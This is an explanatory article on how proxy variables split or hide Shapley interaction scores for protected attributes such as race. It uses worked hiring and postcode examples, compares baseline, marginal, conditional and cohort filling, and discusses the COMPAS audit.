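# How proxy variables split or hide Shapley interaction scores for protected attributes

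## What does an interaction score measure, and what does it mean for a model to depend on race?

Shapley interaction scores measure how much of a model's output comes from two or more inputs acting together rather than separately. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In machine learning, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff is the model's output for one person, such as a credit score or a job ranking. An auditor looking for discrimination computes the scores to find out whether a model combines a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender that a decision should not depend on, with other inputs. For instance, a hiring model might add points for a degree when a man holds it but none when a woman does.

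Information about race is usually spread across several inputs, which can include surname, postcode and school. Interaction scores are assigned to particular inputs, so when several inputs carry the same information, each one's score can be small even though the output depends substantially on race.

Suppose a hiring model computes f = 12·q·a, where q is 1 if the applicant holds a certain qualification, a is 1 if the applicant belongs to a protected group, and each is 0 otherwise. A qualified group member scores 12 and everyone else scores 0. This model favours group members, but a minus sign in front would reverse that without changing the analysis. The calculations below are for an applicant with q = a = 1.

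### From a model to a game

In cooperative game theory, a game assigns a payoff to every possible set of players. A model can't do this directly because it needs a value for every input before it can return an output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts its survey of 24 algorithms from this mismatch. To build the game, the auditor has to choose a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Known features take the applicant's own values, and the auditor must fill in the absent ones, usually in one of three ways.

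Baseline filling replaces absent features with one fixed reference input. With a reference value of 0 for both features, the running example gives v(∅) = 0 when nothing is known, v({q}) = 12·1·0 = 0, v({a}) = 12·0·1 = 0 and v({q,a}) = 12. The worked examples use this method unless they state otherwise because it is easy to compute and follow. However, the reference can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, applied to a man, with a reference of all zeros. His gender scores 0 if the data record "male" as 0, but −10 if they record it as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, even though the two versions of the model return the same output for every person.

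Marginal filling, also called interventional, draws the absent values from the data without regard to the known features and averages the model's outputs. Conditional filling, also called observational, draws values that are likely given the known features. The two methods differ when features are correlated. Suppose the auditor has ten past applicants: four qualified group members, one qualified non-member, one unqualified member and four unqualified non-members. To find v({q}), marginal filling keeps q = 1 and draws a from all ten applicants. Half of them are members, so v({q}) = 12·0.5 = 6. Conditional filling draws a only from the five qualified applicants, four of whom are members, so v({q}) = 12·0.8 = 9.6. Chen and colleagues point out two drawbacks of conditional filling: the likely values are hard to estimate, and the scores spread credit among correlated features even if the model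 does not use all of them.

### Credit for a single feature

Given a value function, the Shapley value of a feature is its average added contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. Chen and colleagues explain it through a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's fair share is the average rise in profit when that employee joins colleagues already present. For a game with d features the formula is

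φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

The running example has only two orders, q then a and a then q. In both, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 12, so each feature averages 6. The two values sum to 12, the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output. Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property called efficiency.

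A membership score of 6 would alert most auditors, but it doesn't show how membership affects the output. The model g = 6·q + 6·a also gives this applicant an output of 12 and Shapley values of 6 and 6. In g, every group member receives a bonus of 6, qualified or not. In f, membership and the qualification add to the output only when an applicant has both. An employer would have to fix these two models differently, but the single-feature scores don't distinguish them.

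Single-feature scores can also be zero for a protected attribute that the model uses. If the model is instead f = 12·a·q − 6·a and the applicant is the same, then v(∅) = 0, v({a}) = −6, v({q}) = 0 and v({q,a}) = 6. Revealing membership first lowers the score by 6 points, while revealing it after the qualification raises the score by 6. The Shapley value of a is the average of these two changes, which is 0, and q receives 6. Yet switching a from 0 to 1 moves every applicant's score by 6 points, upward for the qualified and downward for the unqualified. An auditor who read only the Shapley values for this applicant would report that group membership had no influence.

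### Credit for features acting together

What the average conceals becomes visible when the output is broken up by sets of features. The Harsanyi dividend of a set is the part of the output that appears only when all features of the set are present together. It comes from adding and subtracting the values of all the smaller sets inside it:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every T contained in S.

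For a single feature, the dividend is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, it is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of the sentence "he is a green hand". A language model may draw the meaning "beginner" from "green" and "hand" together. Masking either word removes the whole effect, so the dividend behaves like a logical AND.

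Dividends over all sets sum to the model's output. In f = 12·a·q − 6·a, they are −6 for {a}, 0 for {q} and 12 for the pair, for a total of 6. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends from each set it belongs to. Membership (a) therefore gets all of the −6 and half of the 12, which add up to the zero found above.

It is debatable how much a single dividend means. Li and Zhang concede that dividends might be only a mathematical rewriting of the output, since any function can be decomposed this way. They tested networks trained on tables, images and point clouds and found about 20 to 80 sizeable dividends per input. Many of the same sets of variables recurred across inputs and across separately trained networks. This supports reading large dividends as patterns the network learned, though Li and Zhang say they cannot prove it in general. An auditor does not need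 to settle this question, because a non-zero dividend describes how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, however the model computes them.

With more than two features there are many sets to report, and most auditors want one number for each pair. The Shapley interaction index (SII) supplies it. It is the weighted average, over sets of other features, of how much two features add jointly beyond their separate additions. The quantity it averages is the pair's joint effect when the features in T are already known:

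Δ(i,j; T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

and the index itself, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give it, is

SII(i,j) = Σ [ |T|! · (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δ(i,j; T)

with the sum running over every set T that contains neither i nor j. A positive score means that each feature makes the other count for more, and a negative score that each makes the other count for less. When there are only two features, T can only be empty, and the SII equals the pair's dividend. Both f = 12·q·a and f = 12·a·q − 6·a therefore have an interaction of 12, and the additive model g has an interaction of 0. So the interaction score separates the models that the Shapley values confused, and it exposes the dependence that the Shapley value of a missed.

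The dividend for a set of k features, where k is at least 2, adds 1/(k − 1) of its value to the SII of every pair in the set. For example, suppose we add a third feature r, equal to 1 if the applicant has a referral, and the model is f = 12·q·a·r. For an applicant with all three, the only non-zero dividend is 12, for the full set, and each feature has a Shapley value of 4. The joint effect of q and a is 0 without the referral and 12 with it. The formula weights the two cases equally, so SII(q,a) = 6.

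The filling method affects interactions more than one might expect. Here is the original model, f = 12·q·a, scored for the same applicant with the ten past applicants as the data:

| Filling | v(∅) | v({q}) | v({a}) | v({q,a}) | Shapley value of each feature | SII of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Marginal | 4.8 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Conditional | 4.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 12 | 3.6 | −2.4 |

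Marginal and conditional filling give the same Shapley values but interaction scores with opposite signs. The model is the same in every row, and the correlation in the data makes the last figure negative. Once the auditor knows that the applicant is qualified, membership is already likely, so revealing it adds little. Two auditors who report 12 and −2.4 for the same model may both have calculated correctly, so an interaction score is close to meaningless unless its filling method is stated.

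SII scores also do not sum to the difference between the full output and the empty one. In the three-feature example that difference is 12, but the single-feature values alone total 12 and the three pairs add another 18. Two later indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, fix this. For both, the analyst sets a maximum order of interaction, such as pairs, and all scores up to that order sum to the difference. With the maximum set at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature only what it adds on its own, here 0, and divides the rest among the pairs, 4 each. Faith-Shap picks the scores that best approximate v(S) over all sets, which here gives each pair 6 and each single feature −2. Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for favouring the highest order at the expense of the lower ones, and they present Faith-Shap as the more natural extension of the Shapley value. A correct total matters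 less to an auditor who asks about one particular pair than to someone who has to account for a whole decision, and the SII remains the usual choice in software.

### Three meanings of "depends on race"

All of these indices start from the model's outputs, but people who say that a model "depends on race" often mean something else. They may mean that the output changes when only the race input changes. They may mean that the output is statistically associated with race, so that one group tends to score higher. Or they may mean that race causally affects the output through other variables, as when segregation affects which school people attend and the school affects their score.

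A model with no race input can still give different average scores to different racial groups. Suppose the employer in the running example deletes a and uses the model 12·q instead. Among the ten past applicants, four of the five group members are qualified but only one of the five non-members is, so members average 9.6 points and non-members 2.4, a gap of 7.2. A model can also use race and give both groups the same average score. If f = 12·a·q − 6·a and half of the group members are qualified, members and non-members both average 0, although switching the membership input changes every individual's score.

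Whether race causes the gap of 7.2 depends on facts outside the model. If discrimination in schooling affected who obtained the qualification, there is a causal path from race to score. If the employer advertised the post through a professional association whose members were mostly qualified people from the protected group, the same ten records could arise without such a path. Querying the model cannot distinguish these cases, because it computes 12·q in both. The causal reading also has a conceptual problem, since it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while holding everything else fixed. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) notes that race is socially constructed and fits poorly into the discrete categories that much of the technical literature assumes.

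Testing only a model's outcomes can miss a hidden use of race. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) first describes a bank that uses race openly and another that uses zip code instead. It then compares two lending models whose outcomes have no association with race. In one, an intermediate calculation predicts race from the zip code, and the decision uses that prediction. In the other, the intermediate calculation is unrelated to race. Both would pass a test on outcomes alone. The paper's method distinguishes them by analyzing the classifier's code.

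Shapley scores with baseline or marginal filling address the first of these meanings, a change to the input. Chen and colleagues note that marginal filling intervenes on the model's input numbers, not on the people or circumstances they describe. Conditional filling also includes associations from the data, and these become decisive when the model never receives the protected attribute. None of the three methods by itself establishes a causal effect of race in the world.

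### Proxies and redundant encodings

Deleting a from the running example left a gap because q was a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute, either alone or together with other inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts a first name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, which can be revealing as a whole even if no single visit is.

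Proxies are often useful to the decision. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because neighbourhoods are segregated, distance could also be highly correlated with race, so Evolv stopped using it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to determine how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying. Removing every correlated input is rarely practical, because the data can lose much of its value for prediction (*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, 2021).

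The term "redundant encoding" goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), whose appendix contains a "Catalog of Evils" that a fair classifier should prevent. The first is blatant discrimination, where a decision-maker explicitly tests for membership in a protected group and gives members a worse outcome. In discrimination based on redundant encoding, the decision-maker uses a different test that is equivalent in practice. The paper presents this as a refutation of "fairness through blindness", the idea that ignoring race or sex is enough. It cites an informal study of Facebook friendships, which found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends predicted whether he was himself interested in men, so deleting his own entry would hide little. It also lists redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there,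 as a well-known case. The paper stresses that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists, and adds that redundant encodings make decisions, already difficult to explain, even harder to explain, a problem that also affects Shapley scores.

Barocas and Selbst (2014) applied the idea to American discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the California Law Review in 2016. Legal writers still use their account. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes their definition, under which other data happen to encode membership in a protected class, and applies it to a bank whose lending model uses postcodes but not skin colour. Barocas and Selbst described a property of the data rather than the substitute test described by Dwork and colleagues, so their version applies even when no one has looked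 for a substitute. In their testimony, they judged unintentional discrimination the more pressing concern because it is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook.

Redundancy is the part of a "redundant encoding" that matters for interaction scores. The same protected information is present in several inputs, so removing one leaves it available. Cheng and colleagues trace a statistical version of this idea to a leading textbook, which argues that if many inputs each correlate slightly with race, a classifier that uses enough of them can infer race with a probability approaching one. The argument assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which they seldom are. To test this in practice, the researchers tried to predict self-reported race from the electronic health records of more than 7.7 million American patients. Names and addresses provided most of the predictive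 power. More than 1,000 other features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and procedures, added little, and the predictions remained noisy.

So a large dataset does not necessarily reveal race many times over. But this finding comes from a single domain and concerns what medical features add to names and addresses, which are already strong proxies. Cheng and colleagues also cite results that point the other way and suggest that an auditor who picks proxies by intuition will miss some. In mortgage data from Boston, ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than zip codes did. In another study, models could often distinguish Black from White patients by their clinical notes, while more than 40 physicians could not.

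### What the auditor can see

In the cases that follow, the auditor is outside the organisation that built the model. She can submit inputs and read the outputs, and she has some data on the people the model scores, but she cannot see the code, the parameters or the training process. She therefore cannot use methods such as the one in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, which has to find the intermediate calculation inside the classifier.

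Shapley scores suit an auditor who can only query the model, because computing v(S) requires nothing more. But exact scores require v(S) for every set of features, and a game with d features has 2^d sets. With 20 features, that is 1,048,576 values, and with marginal or conditional filling each value is an average over many queries. In practice the auditor samples sets, which introduces random error and makes it hard to tell a small score from zero.

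Organisations that hold their own model can compute interaction scores much more efficiently if it consists of decision trees, as many models for tabular data do. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes Shapley interactions of any order directly from the structure of the trees. In benchmarks on an ordinary processor, it computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the standard TreeSHAP method. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged the pairwise code into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models. Developers therefore need little computing time to produce pairwise scores, and may well give them to an auditor as evidence. An outside auditor can train a tree model on the original model's answers to her queries and score that copy instead, a technique Wettenstein and colleagues mention. Her scores apply to the original only as far as the copy is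 accurate.

The auditor's data may well not include race. Cheng and colleagues explain that many American lenders do not collect this information, and that federal rules prohibit some of them from doing so. Auditors usually estimate race from a person's surname and address instead, with more error for some groups than for others. The more accurately the inputs predict race, the better the auditor can measure disparities, but the better the model can also reconstruct race from the same information.

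## What can the scores show when race is not an input?

An auditor can still estimate how much of a model's output to credit to race when race is not an input. She adds each person's race, or an estimate of it, to the game as an extra player. The value v(S) is still defined for sets that contain race because it is an average of model outputs, and knowing someone's race can change which feature values she averages over. Whether race can receive any credit depends on how she fills in the absent features.

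### A postcode model under two filling methods

Suppose an employer ranks applicants with f = 12·p, where p is 1 if the applicant lives in certain postcodes and 0 otherwise. As before, a is 1 for members of the protected group. Each variable equals 1 for half of the applicants, and the two are equal for 90% of them. The auditor scores an applicant with a = p = 1.

The two filling methods give the same result for three of the four values she needs. The average output is 6 when nothing is known, and the output is 12 when the postcode is known, whether or not race is also known. The methods differ when only race is known. Marginal filling draws postcodes from all applicants, so v({a}) = 6. Conditional filling draws them from group members, 90% of whom live in the flagged postcodes, so v({a}) = 12·0.9 = 10.8.

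| Filling | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({p}) | v({a,p}) | Race | Postcode | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional | 6 | 10.8 | 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 3.6 | −4.8 |

In the conditional row, race adds 4.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the postcode, for an average of 2.4. The postcode adds 6 when it comes first and 1.2 when it comes after race, for an average of 3.6.

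The interaction of −4.8 measures the redundancy between race and postcode. It does not show the model combining them, since the model reads only the postcode. Revealing race alone raises the expected output by 4.8, and revealing the postcode alone raises it by 6. Revealing both raises it by only 6, not 10.8, because the two features share information worth 4.8. If race and postcode were unrelated, the interaction would be 0. If they always agreed, it would be −6, and each would have a Shapley value of 3.

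Redundancy can also produce a positive interaction. For a non-member outside the flagged postcodes (a = p = 0), race lowers the expected output by 4.8, the postcode lowers it by 6, and together they lower it by 6, so the interaction is +4.8. The auditor therefore has to compare the sign of the interaction with the direction of the separate effects before she reads it as redundancy.

She learns nothing about this employer from the zeros in the marginal row, because she could have predicted them without querying the model. If race is not an input to the model, adding it to any set of known features leaves v(S) unchanged under marginal filling. Its Shapley value and all its interactions must therefore be zero, whatever the other inputs are and however closely they track race.

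### The dispute over indirect influence

Researchers disagree about whether race should be able to receive credit when it is not an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. In its account, Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it alone never changes the output, while Adler and colleagues hold that a feature's information may still reach the model through the remaining features, and that an audit for redlining has to look for it there.

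Those who think race should score zero have stated their view as an axiom. Shapley's original theory already requires a score of zero for any player who adds nothing to any set. Conditional filling satisfies that rule, because race moves the expected output in the postcode game from 6 to 10.8. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter rule, also called Dummy, which refers to the model instead of the game. A feature must score zero if changing its value, with all other inputs fixed, never changes the model's output. Conditional filling breaks this rule. There is also a practical argument for giving race a zero. An employer who learns that race received 2.4 points cannot remove race from f = 12·p. The employer can only change how postcodes are used, and marginal filling gives postcodes all 6 points.

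Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, object to giving unused variables no credit, because an algorithm would then automatically count as fair if its owner left out the protected variable. They concede that crediting an unused variable is controversial but consider it essential when the question is fairness.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional filling is right in general. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. Marginal filling gave it no credit, while conditional filling gave it a sizeable share and reduced the other features' scores. They see conditional filling as a way to detect a model that depends implicitly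 on an excluded sensitive feature, though they add that an analyst could also check correlations directly to find proxies.

Two further experiments in the same paper favour different scores, one marginal and the other conditional. The first ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top ones with their average values, one at a time. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score equals the change that such a replacement produces. The second experiment simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, since it also credited genes that the model had left out because it used correlated ones instead. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change is in the situation of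 the loan experiment, while an auditor who wants to know whether decisions carry information about race is closer to that of the gene experiment.

Researchers have not settled on one method since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice of value function often matters most in Shapley-based attribution, and sets out the opposing recommendations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional filling confuses association with causation, and recommended marginal filling for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional filling for risk management, because marginal filling tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur and can give strongly correlated features implausibly large scores.

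### What each choice costs

Kumar and colleagues describe the decision as a catch-22. Conditional filling needs a separate distribution of the absent features for every set of known ones, so the auditor has to estimate most of these distributions with a second model, whose errors affect the scores. She also has to decide which features count as players. In the postcode game, the postcode receives 6 points if she leaves race out and 3.6 if she includes it, although the employer's model is the same. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a duplicated feature, and warn that two fairness audits of one function could produce different scores.

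A program's label may not settle which method it uses. KernelSHAP is a common program for estimating Shapley values. According to Kumar and colleagues, its designers defined the scores by conditional filling, but the program assumes independent features and so approximates marginal filling. TreeSHAP has a version that estimates conditional averages from the training records that end up in each branch of a decision tree. That version still cannot credit race if race was not an input, because the trees hold no information about variables they were not trained on. An auditor who receives "conditional" scores from a developer should therefore ask how the program obtained them before relying on a zero for race.

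Marginal filling avoids the second model but runs the first one on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Drawing the third value independently produces records that break this relation, and the model's outputs for them still enter the scores even though its training data contained no such records.

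Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, measured how much this can matter. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In the normal records all features agreed apart from noise, and in the outliers the first five contradicted the rest. Their model identified every outlier, so a correct explanation had to give those five features the highest scores. Marginal filling failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer errors, but it had an advantage because the researchers had created the data and knew the true conditional distributions, which auditors rarely know.

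The same paper reports that marginal filling can miss a model's dependence on sex that conditional filling shows. Frye and colleagues explain that conditional scores reflect the information a feature contains, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula. These scores therefore reveal less about a particular model as its predictions approach the true probabilities, because they increasingly describe how well each feature predicts the outcome in the data. A substantial conditional score for race in an accurate credit model may reflect unequal default rates in the data, and any other equally accurate model would have much the same score.

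### When a zero score is proof of equal outcomes

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) works out when an auditor who finds a score of zero for race can conclude that the model's outputs do not differ by race. Demographic parity means that the output is statistically independent of the protected attribute, so every group has the same distribution of outputs, not merely the same average.

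For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of the protected feature is an exact test of whether the output depends on that feature. Let f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d·x_d, where one of the inputs is the protected attribute Z. Z's Shapley value for each person is its coefficient multiplied by that person's value of Z minus the average. Marginal filling gives this result for any linear model, and conditional filling does too when the features are independent. If Z takes at least two values in the data, its Shapley value is zero for everyone only when its coefficient is zero. Because the other inputs carry no information about Z, the output is independent of Z exactly when that coefficient is zero.

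The result holds only for independent features, which rules out proxies. The postcode model is linear but does not meet this condition. Marginal filling gives race a score of zero for every applicant, yet members average 10.8 points and non-members 1.2.

Conditional filling would detect that gap, but Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample where both methods fail. Let an input X1 take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the protected attribute be Z = X1², which is 1 for half of the people and 4 for the other half. The model reads only X1, and for simplicity let f = X1. Marginal filling gives Z a score of zero because the model does not use it. Under conditional filling, v(∅) = 0. When Z = 4, X1 is equally likely to be −2 or 2, so v({Z}) is also 0, and the same holds for Z = 1. Once X1 is known, Z adds nothing. The Shapley value of Z and its interaction with X1 are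 therefore zero for everyone.

Yet the outputs depend on Z. People with Z = 1 score 1 or −1, and people with Z = 4 score 2 or −2. An employer that accepts everyone above 1.5 would accept half of the Z = 4 group and none of the Z = 1 group. Both fillings miss this difference because they use average outputs, and the two groups differ only in spread.

In this case the auditor can recover the difference by scoring the decision instead of the number it is based on. Suppose the output is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and consider an accepted applicant with X1 = 2. Then v(∅) = 0.25, v({Z}) = 0.5, and both v({X1}) and v({X1,Z}) are 1. Under conditional filling, Z now has a Shapley value of 0.125 and an interaction of −0.25 with X1. A different cut-off could hide the difference again, so the auditor should use the one that the organisation applies. At a cut-off of 0, for example, half of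 each group would be accepted and every score for Z would return to zero.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that the protected feature's own Shapley value cannot establish demographic parity, and they instead test whether all the Shapley values together predict the protected attribute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a co-author's doctoral thesis, includes the paper and still lists it among preprints and work under review. The paper's proof and counterexample are short enough to check by hand, so its publication status matters little for the points made here.

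### Scoring with observed records only

Conditional filling usually requires a model of how the features are related. Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, uses the records themselves instead. The auditor picks one person and, for each feature, marks every record as similar to that person or not. The records that are similar on every feature in S form the cohort, and v(S) is their average output. When S is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset. Adding a feature to S can shrink the cohort but never enlarge it.

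The ten past applicants from the hiring example are enough to try this on 12·q, the employer's model without race. For a qualified group member, the cohort average is 6 when nothing is known, 9.6 when only race is known, and 12 when the qualification is known, whether or not race is also known. Race receives 1.8, the qualification receives 4.2, and their interaction is −3.6. The auditor needed only the ten outputs and the two recorded features, so she did not have to query the model or invent applicants.

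These scores follow the same pattern as the postcode model's, although an employer could defend using a qualification much more easily than using a postcode. Cohort Shapley measures how much knowing someone's race changes the expected output. It does not distinguish a relevant criterion that is unevenly distributed between groups from one that stands in for race, so the auditor has to judge which it is on other grounds.

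Small cohorts are a practical weakness. If just one of the four qualified members had lacked the qualification, race would have received 1.2 instead of 1.8. As the number of features grows, many cohorts shrink to a few people or only the applicant. Mase and colleagues accept this but argue that an average over few real people is still better than a prediction for an impossible person, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. For continuous features such as income, the scores also depend on how close the analyst decides two values must be to count as similar.

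Scores can also cancel out when averaged over people. In the postcode example, race scores 2.4 for each member and −2.4 for each non-member, so its average is zero. The 2019 paper offers a version that squares the distance between the cohort's average and the overall average before calculating the scores. Each applicant in the postcode example then has a total of 36, split into 11.52 for race and 24.48 for the postcode. The interaction is −23.04 for every applicant, so it no longer averages to zero.

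The 2021 paper applied the original, unsquared method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Race was not among its inputs. The researchers had no access to the algorithm, but they had its predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with each person's race, gender, age group, number of prior offences and type of charge. They coded a prediction of reoffending as 1 and anything else as 0. Revealing race raised the expected prediction for every Black defendant, by 0.067 on average, and lowered it for every White defendant, by 0.101 on average.

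The averages for all five features add up to 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants. The difference, about 25 percentage points, is the gap between the shares of each group that COMPAS predicted would reoffend. Race accounts for 16.8 points of that gap, or roughly two-thirds. This share does not measure the weight COMPAS gave to race, because if the tool used an input that correlates with race and is missing from the five features, that input's effect could appear under race. Mase and colleagues warn that including a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of their results, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair.

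They also scored the prediction errors, which addresses the possibility that race merely tracks real differences in reoffending. The error is the actual outcome minus the prediction, so a negative value means the tool overestimated the risk. Revealing race moved the expected error by −0.035 on average for Black defendants and by +0.054 for White defendants. The predictions were therefore too high for Black defendants and too low for White defendants, relative to the average error. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the association between race and the predictions, but cohort Shapley doesn't show how the tool would have rated a given defendant if they were of another race.

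Mase, Owen and Seiler, who invented cohort Shapley, later compared it with seven other methods in *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022). They list two methods that can credit a variable the model does not use (cohort Shapley and one by Frye and colleagues) and two that use only observed records (cohort Shapley and TreeSHAP). Of the eight, only cohort Shapley could be applied to the COMPAS data, because the others need access to the model. Its drawbacks include the time needed to compute exact scores, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. The comparison covers the methods' properties, not their accuracy. Mase and colleagues argue that comparing accuracy could not settle which definition is most appropriate, because there are no known true scores to check against.

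## How do several proxies divide one interaction into small scores?

An employer that deletes race from its data usually leaves more than one proxy behind, and a model can use all of them at once. In the running example, the interaction between the qualification and group membership was worth 12 points. When several proxies replace membership, this interaction splits into smaller ones between the qualification and each proxy. The size of these smaller interactions depends on the number of proxies. The proxies' Shapley values also depend on the filling method.

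### A model that averages its proxies

Suppose the employer replaces a with m proxies, p1 to pm, each equal to 1 if it points to membership of the protected group and 0 otherwise. The new model multiplies the qualification by their average:

f = 12·q·(p1 + … + pm)/m

A qualified applicant whose proxies all equal 1 scores 12, just as a qualified group member did under 12·q·a. With baseline filling, v(S) = 12k/m if the auditor knows q and k of the proxies, and v(S) = 0 if she does not know q. Once she knows q, each proxy therefore adds 12/m points, regardless of how many others she knows. Only the m pairs of q and one proxy have non-zero dividends, so each q–proxy interaction is 12/m and each interaction between two proxies is 0. Each dividend is split equally between q and the proxy, so q has a Shapley value of 6 and each proxy has a value of 6/m. The proxies' values total 6, the same as membership's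 Shapley value in the original model.

With 12 proxies, the model has 13 features and 78 pairs. To avoid discussing 78 figures with the employer, an auditor might report only scores of at least 2 points. Twelve of the interactions are 1 point each and the other 66 are 0, so she would report none of them. She would list q, whose Shapley value is 6, but not the proxies, whose values are 0.5 each. Her report would describe a model that rewards a qualification, but a qualified applicant scores 12 if the proxies all equal 1 and 0 if they all equal 0.

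Lowering the threshold to 1 point would catch these twelve interactions, but if thirteen proxies split the same total evenly, each interaction would score about 0.92 and be missed. In general, a threshold of t points misses all of them once more than 12/t proxies split the total evenly. A very low threshold also catches scores that come from sampling error. Ranking the pairs does not solve the problem either, because one unrelated interaction of 1.5 points, say between experience and a language certificate, would rank above all twelve.

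### Exact copies under conditional filling

Conditional filling gives different Shapley values for the same model if the proxies duplicate one another. To keep the arithmetic simple, q and membership now take the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Both values are equally common, q and membership are unrelated, and every proxy is an exact copy of membership. The applicant has a value of 1 for every feature, and the model's output for the applicant is 12.

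If the auditor knows only q, the applicant is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, so the possible outputs, 12 and −12, average to 0. If she knows only the copies, v(S) is also 0, because q could be either value. Once she knows q and one copy, she can infer the other copies, so v(S) = 12 and further copies add nothing.

These values do not depend on which copies the model uses. Using only the first copy would leave each real applicant's output unchanged and produce the same game. With the original 0 and 1 coding, baseline filling also produces this game for a model that awards 12 points to a qualified applicant if at least one proxy equals 1.

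In a random order of q and the m copies, q comes first with probability 1/(m + 1). If it does, the next copy receives all 12 points. Otherwise, q receives them. The Shapley value of q is therefore 12m/(m + 1), and the copies split the remaining 12/(m + 1) equally, so each has a value of 12/(m(m + 1)).

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes a rule in which the interaction of two features equals the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is absent. If q is always present, the first copy to appear receives 12 points, so each copy averages 12/m. If q is absent, the copies are worth nothing. The interaction between q and each copy is therefore 12/m. A copy adds nothing when another copy is always present. When that other copy is absent, m − 1 copies remain and each has a Shapley value of 12/(m(m − 1)). The interaction between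 two copies is therefore −12/(m(m − 1)).

| Number of copies (m) | Shapley value of q | Shapley value of each copy | All copies together | Each q–copy interaction | Each copy–copy interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 10.91 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1.2 | −0.13 |

For the averaging model, baseline filling gives the same q–proxy interactions, but q's total and the proxies' combined total each stay at 6 for every m. Under conditional filling, the proxies' total falls from 6 to 1.09 and q's total rises by the same amount, although no applicant's output has changed. An auditor who followed only the single-feature scores could conclude that the employer now relies more on qualifications and less on group membership.

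As copies are added, the single-feature scores fall below the reporting threshold somewhat sooner than the interactions do. With a threshold of 2 points, the copies' Shapley values disappear from the report at three copies, when each is 1 point. The q–copy interactions stay above the threshold until there are seven copies.

The auditor can notice the redundancy from the negative scores between copies, as with the score between race and postcode earlier. These scores add up to −6 for any number of copies above one. Two copies form a single pair, and its score of −6 is hard to overlook, but ten copies form 45 pairs, each with a score of only about −0.13. With baseline filling, the averaging model's proxy–proxy interactions are 0, so the auditor can't use them to detect the redundancy.

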